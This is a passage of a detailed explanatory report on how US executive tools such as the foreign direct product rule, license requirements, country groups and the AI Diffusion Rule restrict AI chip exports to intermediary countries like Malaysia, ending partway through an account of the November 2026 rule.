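# US executive tools for restricting AI chip exports to intermediary countries

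## How US law reaches a chip sold in another country

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad version of these restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the restrictions exist because China wants the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

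China can also get chips, or the use of them, through other countries. A company in Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates can buy the chips and resell them, or keep them and rent out their computing power over the internet. Such a country is an intermediary, meaning that the controls do not target it but chips or computing power can pass through it to a country they do target. The US executive can restrict sales to an intermediary country by requiring a license for every shipment there, writing to individual sellers, blacklisting particular buyers, or bargaining with the country's government. All of these except bargaining rest on the claim that US law still applies when one foreign company sells another a chip made in a foreign factory.

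### Following one server

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server around eight H100 chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the H100, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it on a process that the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists as TSMC 4N. The manufacturer sells the server to a Malaysian-owned data center company in Malaysia, which resells it a year later. The server has never been in the United States, and neither sale has an American buyer or seller.

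US law reaches foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods made abroad with US technology. The EAR are the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* include several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing has one test for how an item was made and another for its destination.

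A foreign-made AI chip or server meets the production test if it is the "direct product" of certain listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. It also meets the test if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built on listed US technology can therefore bring a whole foundry's AI chips within the rule, even if the chips contain no American parts.

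Under the destination test in the November 2024 text, the rule applied when the seller knew that the item was bound for certain groups of countries, or for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It would not have covered a Taiwanese server bound for a Malaysian-owned company if the seller knew of no onward destination. BIS later made the test worldwide. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing AI chips around the world that it had never enforced. Without that scope, BIS would have had a much weaker basis for requiring a license for shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia.

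BIS uses direct product rules against foreign manufacturers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Bosch, the German engineering group. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components included chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Some of the output went to the Chinese company Huawei without the US license that a 2020 direct product rule required. BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 and said the company's small export controls team had lacked the expertise in 2020 to deal with the new rule.

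Under the older *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations, and for some sensitive items BIS allows no exempt share. The rule is easy to get wrong. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made machines to South Korea. Its compliance staff concluded that this made the machines Korean, using a "substantial transformation" test from import law that the EAR does not contain. BIS treated the machines as American, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, this was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history.

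Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a sale needs a license. That depends on the type of transaction and on several further conditions. Congress set out the types in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018):

- An **export** is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A **reexport** is its shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
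- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

The server's trip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. It has needed a license since November 19, 2026, because BIS put Malaysia on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion that day. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user, use or place that its sale did not permit. Before then, the rules BIS was enforcing did not require a license for Malaysia as a destination.

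The legal requirements for a resale depend on the buyer. If another Malaysian company buys the server, the sale is an in-country transfer, and BIS's requirement for Malaysia covers transfers within the country as well as shipments to it. If the buyer is in Shenzhen, the sale is a reexport to China, which BIS will presumptively refuse to license. The Malaysian company might also keep the server and rent it to a Chinese AI developer. The server then stays in Malaysia under the same owner, but its end use has changed, and under the November 2026 rule that change can require a license if the rented computing power is large enough.

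The controls can apply to a gift, a loan or a move between two subsidiaries as well as a sale, because Congress told the President to apply them "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". Congress also made it unlawful to buy, store, use or sell an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, which puts the second and third owners at legal risk along with the first. In the 2018 text, the civil penalty is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The statute does not settle how much a small reseller with no American business has to fear from these penalties, because that depends on enforcement.

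### What Congress handed over

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its central provision states that the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". BIS can apply the controls to the Malaysian company because the provision covers foreign persons.

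The Act gives most of the detailed powers to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and create exceptions. The Secretary can also tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license, which is the basis for the letters BIS sends to chipmakers. Finally, the Secretary can take any other action necessary to carry out the Act that the law does not otherwise prohibit.

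The Act's reach abroad depends on the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Congress did not define. BIS settled its meaning by regulation. In 2022 it gathered its direct product rules into the part of the EAR on scope. According to the Federal Register (2022) notice, these rules determine whether a foreign-produced item is subject to the EAR. The executive thus decided that a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US jurisdiction, and it has since widened the circumstances in which one does.

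The other gap concerns services. Congress defined an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and renting out a chip's computing power does not fit comfortably under any of these. This probably helps to explain why BIS built its November 2026 control on remote access (using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip) around the sale of chips to a data center. The control does not formally cover the rental.

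Congress set some limits on export controls. The executive is to use them only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential or to further foreign policy significantly. It is also to seek matching controls from other governments. Congress also warned in the Act that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources. These limits are formally conditions, because the executive may use its authority only to further all of the listed objectives. But Congress also removed the ordinary means of enforcing such conditions against an agency in court, so they seem to work more as instructions than as binding limits.

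### Rules that bind on the day they appear

Most US agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they make a rule. They publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, publish a final version and usually wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to review it under the same statute. In the 2018 Act, Congress exempted export control functions from both the rulemaking and the court review provisions, and the exemption is unchanged in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section. BIS routinely cites this exemption. In a February 2025 notice, BIS also said that its chip rules involve a military or foreign affairs function, which would exempt them from notice and comment even without the 2018 Act.

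The executive still has some duties under the Act. BIS must offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. The President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR and explain the purpose of the change, but the Act sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no vote. Congress was stricter about countries that support terrorism, for which the executive must give certain committees 30 days' notice before it issues a license. The Act has no equivalent requirement for AI chips bound for Malaysia or China.

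The agency usually uses this freedom to issue an interim final rule, which has full legal force from its effective date while the agency collects comments it may use to revise the rule later. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an example. BIS filed it for public inspection on November 16, it became binding on publication three days later, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. An earlier chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rule on direct products and chipmaking equipment, took effect on December 2, 2024, three days before it was published, according to its official record.

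BIS received 43 comments on its October 2022 rule. Some commenters asked it to consult industry before issuing such broad rules, and others wanted more time before rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. It also said that comments on the interim rule were a way to fix unintended effects afterwards, and in 2023 it simplified the definition of a controlled chip.

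The stockpiling argument seems right for rules that tighten controls. It is much weaker for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which loosened the policy on some sales to China. BIS issued it as a final rule with immediate effect and no comment period, although buyers have no reason to stockpile before controls are relaxed. Speed also produces mistakes. In January 2025 BIS published a wrong license requirement for its main entry on AI chips and had to correct it the following month.

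### Four grounds for requiring a license

Once an item is subject to the EAR, BIS can require a license because of what the item is, where it is going, who will get it or what they will do with it. A single sale can require a license on several of these grounds.

Whether the US rules on AI chips apply depends first on how the product is classified. BIS's Commerce Control List gives every controlled product a classification number. AI chips are in entry 3A090 and computers containing them are in 4A090, with related ".z" entries for other equipment built around such chips. Together, these products are called advanced computing items. The AI chip rules mostly don't apply to a product below the thresholds in these entries, whoever buys it, though other controls may still apply.

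Controls by destination apply to countries, which BIS sorts into groups, and several of these groups recur in the chip rules. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the rules name Macau alongside that group. D:1 and D:4 are broader groups of countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns, respectively. A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners, which BIS has at times exempted even when they also appear in a D group. Since 2023, BIS has generally required a license for advanced chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5. The November 2026 rule restored that requirement and added the five named countries, including Malaysia.

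Group membership is a policy tool because BIS can move a country by amending a list. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department ended its arms embargo on the country. A company headquartered in Phnom Penh then no longer counted as a company from an embargoed country, though Cambodia stayed in D:1.

End-user controls apply to a buyer wherever it operates. The broadest one for chips, the headquarters rule, requires a license to supply advanced computing items to any entity based in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent based there, even if the entity is somewhere else. Sellers therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur well before they needed one for Malaysia as a whole. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that BIS restated the rule on May 31, 2026. BIS also keeps an Entity List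 of named buyers.

An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. BIS has one for supercomputers in China and other D:5 countries, and the November 2026 rule added another for data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS also made the *de minimis* exemption unavailable under the newer control, so the control still applies to covered US-origin chips when they are built into a foreign-made machine.

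End-use controls and many end-user controls depend on the seller's "knowledge", which the EAR defines more broadly than everyday English does. A seller has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded what it had been told or deliberately avoided finding out. "Reason to know" means the same thing.

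BIS applied this idea to Cadence, an American maker of chip design software. It alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. It also alleged that Cadence was aware of circumstances that should have prompted further checks. Some exports to a related entity went ahead even after Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million in July 2025.

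A destination-based control mostly avoids this problem. The Taiwanese manufacturer knows it is shipping to Malaysia, so it has to apply for a license before the server leaves, whatever it suspects about the buyer. With an end-use control, the seller makes the first judgment, and BIS may have to prove years later what the seller knew. This is a large part of why governments impose country-wide requirements when they distrust the paperwork.

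### Who decides, and with what leaning

License applications go to Commerce. Congress required the "participation of appropriate Federal agencies" in the decision and endorsed the procedure in Executive Order 12981 of 1995, under which State, Defense and Energy also review applications. An interagency body called the Operating Committee for Export Policy takes up disagreements between the departments. The endorsement and the target of deciding within about 30 days are each only a "sense of Congress", so neither binds the executive. The Act forbids charging applicants a fee. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS's average processing speed fell in the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

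Reviewers do not start from a blank page. For each kind of license, BIS publishes a review standard:

- Under a **presumption of approval**, the agencies grant the license unless they find a reason not to. In 2023 BIS adopted this standard for AI chips going to countries outside D:5 and Macau, except where the buyer had its headquarters in one of those places.
- Under **case-by-case review**, the agencies weigh the facts of the application with no announced leaning. BIS chose this for the data center control of November 2026.
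- Under a **presumption of denial**, they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should not. This has been the default for AI chips going to China.

A license requirement can therefore mean anything from paperwork and a delay to a near ban. The review policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some China sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

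The January 2026 change covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The applicant must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for reexports to China and for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s bound for Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial if it wants them in Kuala Lumpur. This is an odd result for a system meant to keep computing power out of China, though one possible rationale is that direct exports give BIS a chance to inspect and count the chips.

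Outsiders cannot easily tell how Commerce applies the presumptions in practice, because the department must keep license applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can request them, but can publish them only after a vote of the full committee.

### Measuring a chip

Everything so far assumes that the H100 counts as a controlled chip. BIS decides that with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the February 2025 correction, prints the entry in full:

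TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers by convention count each one as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. One can therefore multiply the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input. The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Without this adjustment, a chip would look twice as powerful merely for working at lower precision.

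If a chip's result varies with bit length, the highest result counts. The speed used in the calculation must be for "dense" matrices. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, a feature called sparsity, and datasheets tend to advertise the faster speed this allows.

For the H100 in its SXM version, the one common in large servers, the NVIDIA (2023) datasheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is with sparsity, and the dense figure is half of it, or 1,979. Hence:

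TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures also give a TPP of 15,832. At that length the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 989.5 trillion without, and the calculation multiplies the second figure by 16. At 64 bits the chip performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288, but the highest result governs. The slower PCIe version of the H100 has a TPP of 12,104.

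The thresholds in entry 3A090 combine TPP with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic silicon:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

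A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold, so its density is irrelevant. Density matters for smaller chips because, without a density threshold, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell them for use together. The entry also excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, so most ordinary graphics cards are exempt.

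The TPP of individual chips can be added together. The eight H100s in the Taiwanese server have a combined TPP of 126,656, and the total for a building full of servers is calculated the same way. In November 2026, BIS used such totals to define how much computing power a data center abroad could supply to Chinese companies before its next shipment of chips required a license.

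## Third-country chip rules from 2023 to mid-2026

The broad controls of October 2022 restricted sales of AI chips to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers with those chips outside China. In response, it extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. In January 2025, it issued a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration shelved two days before most of it would have become binding.

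### Licenses for the Gulf, and for Chinese companies abroad

The 2023 rule took effect on November 17. BIS replaced "China and Macau" in the license requirement for AI chips with Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding countries also in A:5 or A:6. D:4, the missile technology group, added the Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), as well as Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. D:1 added Vietnam, Kazakhstan and several of Kazakhstan's neighbors, and D:5 added embargoed countries such as Russia and Iran. Israel was in D:4 but was exempt because it was also in A:6. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were in none of the three groups.

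BIS said it wanted to impair diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. The country groups fit that aim only loosely because BIS had drawn them up for other purposes. A country's place on a missile proliferation list, for example, has little to do with whether its companies resell servers.

The requirement was also fairly mild. Most buyers in the Gulf faced a presumption of approval, so the license mainly gave BIS a chance to review sales. BIS created an exception for less powerful chips (paragraph b of entry 3A090) and some consumer products. Sellers could ship these to the Gulf without notifying the agency, while shipments to China required notice and a 25-day review.

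The headquarters rule, which covers companies based in D:5 or Macau and their subsidiaries abroad, was stricter. BIS placed it among the end-use and end-user controls, in § 744.23(a)(3). It required a license everywhere outside the three country groups if the seller knew that the chips were destined for such a company. Inside the country groups, sellers already needed a license, and BIS would presumptively refuse it for these buyers. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up cloud servers in other countries and keep training their AI models there. The rule applied even in allied countries, so it restricted sales to a Chinese cloud company's data center in Frankfurt just as it did to one in Kuala Lumpur.

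A Malaysian-owned company could still buy as many H100s as it liked and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS knew about this problem in 2023, when it asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules for identifying their customers. Its next step, in October 2024, was to make exports easier by opening its "validated end user" program to data centers. An operator in a country such as the UAE could win approval once, accept security conditions and then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

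### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives a different rationale from the earlier controls, which were based on a judgment that even a small number of chips could help a hostile country's military. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips in all other countries, because developers need large clusters to train the most capable AI models. BIS wanted companies to build those clusters where the risk of diversion or misuse was comparatively low. In the press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the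 United States and closely allied countries.

The rule required a license to send the most advanced AI chips, those in 3A090.a and related entries, to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the country, the buyer and the quantity. It also required a license to export the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10^26 computational operations.

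Lawyers sorted the countries into three tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 close partners. Outside Europe these were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. In Europe they were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based there, with parents also based there, could generally buy chips without a license if they signed a certification.
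- **Tier 2** was every country in neither of the other tiers, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Gulf states.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of D:5, China among them. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.

For an ordinary license application from a Tier 2 country, BIS would have presumed approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and refused after that. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the cap was about 49,900 H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip. The figure is usually rounded to 50,000, as in Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's cap with speculative applications.

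A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security created a list for such countries, but the list is empty in the February version of its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A buyer outside D:5 and Macau could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, provided neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered there. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and within 30 days send BIS a certificate that the buyer was under its annual limit. The exception seems to have been one of the weaker parts of the design because the limit applied to each buyer, so someone who controlled ten apparently unrelated companies could in principle have ordered 17,000 H100s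 a year without a license.

Buyers who wanted far more could apply to become validated end users. BIS split the 2024 program in two:

- A **national validated end user** could be based in any country outside D:5 and Macau. It needed a separate authorization for each country in which it built data centers, and each authorization came with its own limit.
- A **universal validated end user** had to be based in Tier 1, with any parent there too. A single authorization let it build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, subject to limits on how it spread its computing power around the world.

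The limits for a buyer based in Tier 2 come out as follows, with the conversion to H100s again at 15,832 TPP per chip:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country through 2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary license after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country through 2027 | 99,800 |
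| National validated end user | 1.58 billion per company per country at the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |

BIS chose the figures for national validated end users to keep them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

Universal validated end users could put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

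A country could therefore receive more chips than its cap. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a company whose licensed purchases count toward its host country's cap until it becomes a national validated end user. The company then has its own allocation, and its new chips no longer count toward the country's cap. Several such companies could operate in one country. BIS said the caps were meant to encourage buyers to meet the conditions for validated status.

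King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) lists the conditions, which included physical, cyber and personnel security standards and a twice-yearly report accounting for the chips at each facility. Applicants also had to show they did not depend on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies. BIS was therefore using access to American chips both to prevent diversion and to push Chinese hardware out of other countries' data centers.

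The rule also partly addressed the rental problem. Tier 1 buyers using the license exception had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not let companies from outside Tier 1 rent enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Validated end users faced a similar restriction. BIS placed no new restrictions on using finished AI models through apps or programming interfaces.

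### Objections

Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), a law firm alert published four days after the rule's release, describes considerable pushback from US allies and American AI companies, who argued that the rule could make the United States less competitive and hold back innovation.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argues that Washington would create an artificial scarcity of chips in about 150 countries and then choose a few American companies to distribute them. It was also unclear which combinations of company and country regulators would favor for national validated status.

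The point about American companies is persuasive, because only companies from Tier 1 countries could get the universal authorization. Wiley also expected the largest US cloud providers to be the main early recipients. A Malaysian data center company would have had to apply country by country, under fixed limits, while an American competitor could build in Malaysia under a single approval.

The claim about scarcity is harder to assess. A cluster of 49,900 H100s, at its theoretical peak speed for 16-bit operations, would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Real training runs are slower, but this was still a lot of computing power for a country with a small AI industry. For a large country, the cap could have been very restrictive, since all ordinary buyers had to share it and it was the same for India as for Malta. Its effect would have depended on how readily BIS validated individual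 companies, and the rule was shelved before that became clear.

Allied governments had reason to object to the tiers. Only 10 of the 27 European Union members were in Tier 1. Poland and Portugal were in Tier 2 with the UAE, although companies in the EU's single market expect to be able to build a data center in any member state. BIS said it had chosen Tier 1 countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI to further shared security interests. It did not explain country by country why the others had failed this test.

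BIS presented the allocations as a three-year roadmap that would make the rules predictable, but it set no allocations for 2028 or later and promised only an annual review. So investors in a data center that would take years to build and fill could not know how many chips it would eventually be allowed.

BIS's best argument for requiring export licenses worldwide was probably that they would show the agency where the chips were, who owned them and what they were for. Until then, a seller could ship thousands of H100s to a Malaysian-owned company without applying to BIS. A worldwide requirement would also have made it less useful to move a purchase from one country to another. Those benefits did not obviously require a cap on each country, and the caps seem to have caused much of the opposition.

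### Shelved but still on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the agency told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, said it would formalize the rescission in a Federal Register notice, and promised a replacement.

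The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. For 18 months, the regulations contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had told companies it would not enforce. BIS even amended the text during that period. In January 2026, it loosened its policy on some chip sales to China by revising a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had created (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

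In practice, the license requirements went back to roughly those of 2023. Sellers still needed licenses to export to the Gulf states, which gave Washington something to offer when it negotiated AI agreements with their governments. Sellers did not need a license to supply a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule's limits on renting out computing power also went unenforced.

The administration considered a narrower replacement for the Diffusion Rule. On July 4, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to the two countries. Anonymous sources said the rule was meant to stop China from getting Nvidia's chips through intermediaries there, and that the draft could still change. Officials planned to issue the new controls when they formally rescinded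 the Diffusion Rule, according to the Malay Mail (2025).

The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* adds that the draft kept strict controls on China and more than 40 other countries and would have let some companies continue shipping without a license for several months. This grace period suggests that officials wanted to avoid interrupting data center projects.

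Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft named two countries because officials suspected smuggling through them, and it left most others alone. That would have been easier to defend to allies, but smugglers can more easily move to a neighboring country when only exports to two countries need licenses. BIS did not issue the rule in 2025. It returned to naming particular countries in November 2026, when Malaysia was one of the five it chose.

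### How the headquarters rule seemed to disappear

The shelved Diffusion Rule also created doubt about the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies, which BIS had never meant to drop. Because the rule required a license to export the top chips to any country, BIS no longer needed a separate requirement for those companies. It moved the top chips from the headquarters rule in § 744.23(a)(3) to the new worldwide requirement, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers. The less powerful chips in 3A090.b stayed in the old section.

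BIS then announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. The headquarters rule's original place in the regulations now covered only less powerful chips, and the requirement for the H100 was in the part BIS had said it would not enforce. Read literally, the announcement meant that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a license for the less powerful chips but not for the most powerful ones. Nothing in the regulations clearly ruled out this absurd result, though a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against relying on it.

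BIS left the question open for about a year. On May 31, 2026, it published a one-page document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Responding to what it described as recent questions from companies, the guidance confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for the top chips when the buyer was a Chinese-headquartered company in a country that had not needed a license before the Diffusion Rule.

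The reasoning was that BIS had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. The headquarters requirement dated from November 2023, so it remained in force even though the Diffusion Rule had moved it. BIS was therefore enforcing § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) against sales to Chinese-owned companies but not against sales to most others.

This account of what BIS had intended is sensible, but it is less convincing about what companies could have known. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* notes that BIS had never formally rescinded the rule and that the confusion could have led companies to violate the controls inadvertently. It adds that BIS referred readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may mean that the agency expected companies to review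 their past sales.

The move to a different section may also have made the requirement stricter. The 2023 version applied only when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for a Chinese-headquartered company, a condition the guidance did not repeat. A seller whose customer had hidden its Chinese parent might therefore have had a defense under the old section but not under the new one, although BIS did not address the point.

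The guidance did not require "bona fide" operators of existing data centers to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips, "until further notice from BIS", if they were otherwise following the rules. This relief did not cover new purchases. A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia that had bought H100s during the year of confusion could apparently keep running them, but its supplier had to decide whether to report the sale.

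## The November 2026 rule on five countries and overseas data centers

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with narrower controls. Companies now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company. They also need a license to supply any data center abroad that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, citing an executive order.

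BIS released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang had admitted to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had been considering both main controls since well before the scandal, though it may explain the rule's timing. In 2023, BIS asked cloud providers about identifying their customers, and by July 2025 Commerce had drafted a license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand.

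### Licenses for five more countries

After the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement ended, BIS went back to requiring licenses for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five named countries. The requirement covers AI chips, the servers containing them and related software and technology. It also applies to sales within each country.

BIS says it chose the countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the preamble it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a risk can be above normal and still be tolerable. A government can't tell from either one what it would have to do to get its country off the list.

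The 2025 draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand, so buyers could have moved purchases to Singapore or Indonesia. The November list makes that harder, though a smuggler could still try the Philippines. To address this, the rule lets the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS could already add countries by amending its regulations, so the provision may matter mainly as a warning. The provision does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which the Secretary must generally consult under the 2018 Act.

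The license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips destined for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive any number of H100s without a license under this part of the rule. In return, the government gets regular (according to Stan, monthly) reports on the shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports, and this will often be the server manufacturer.

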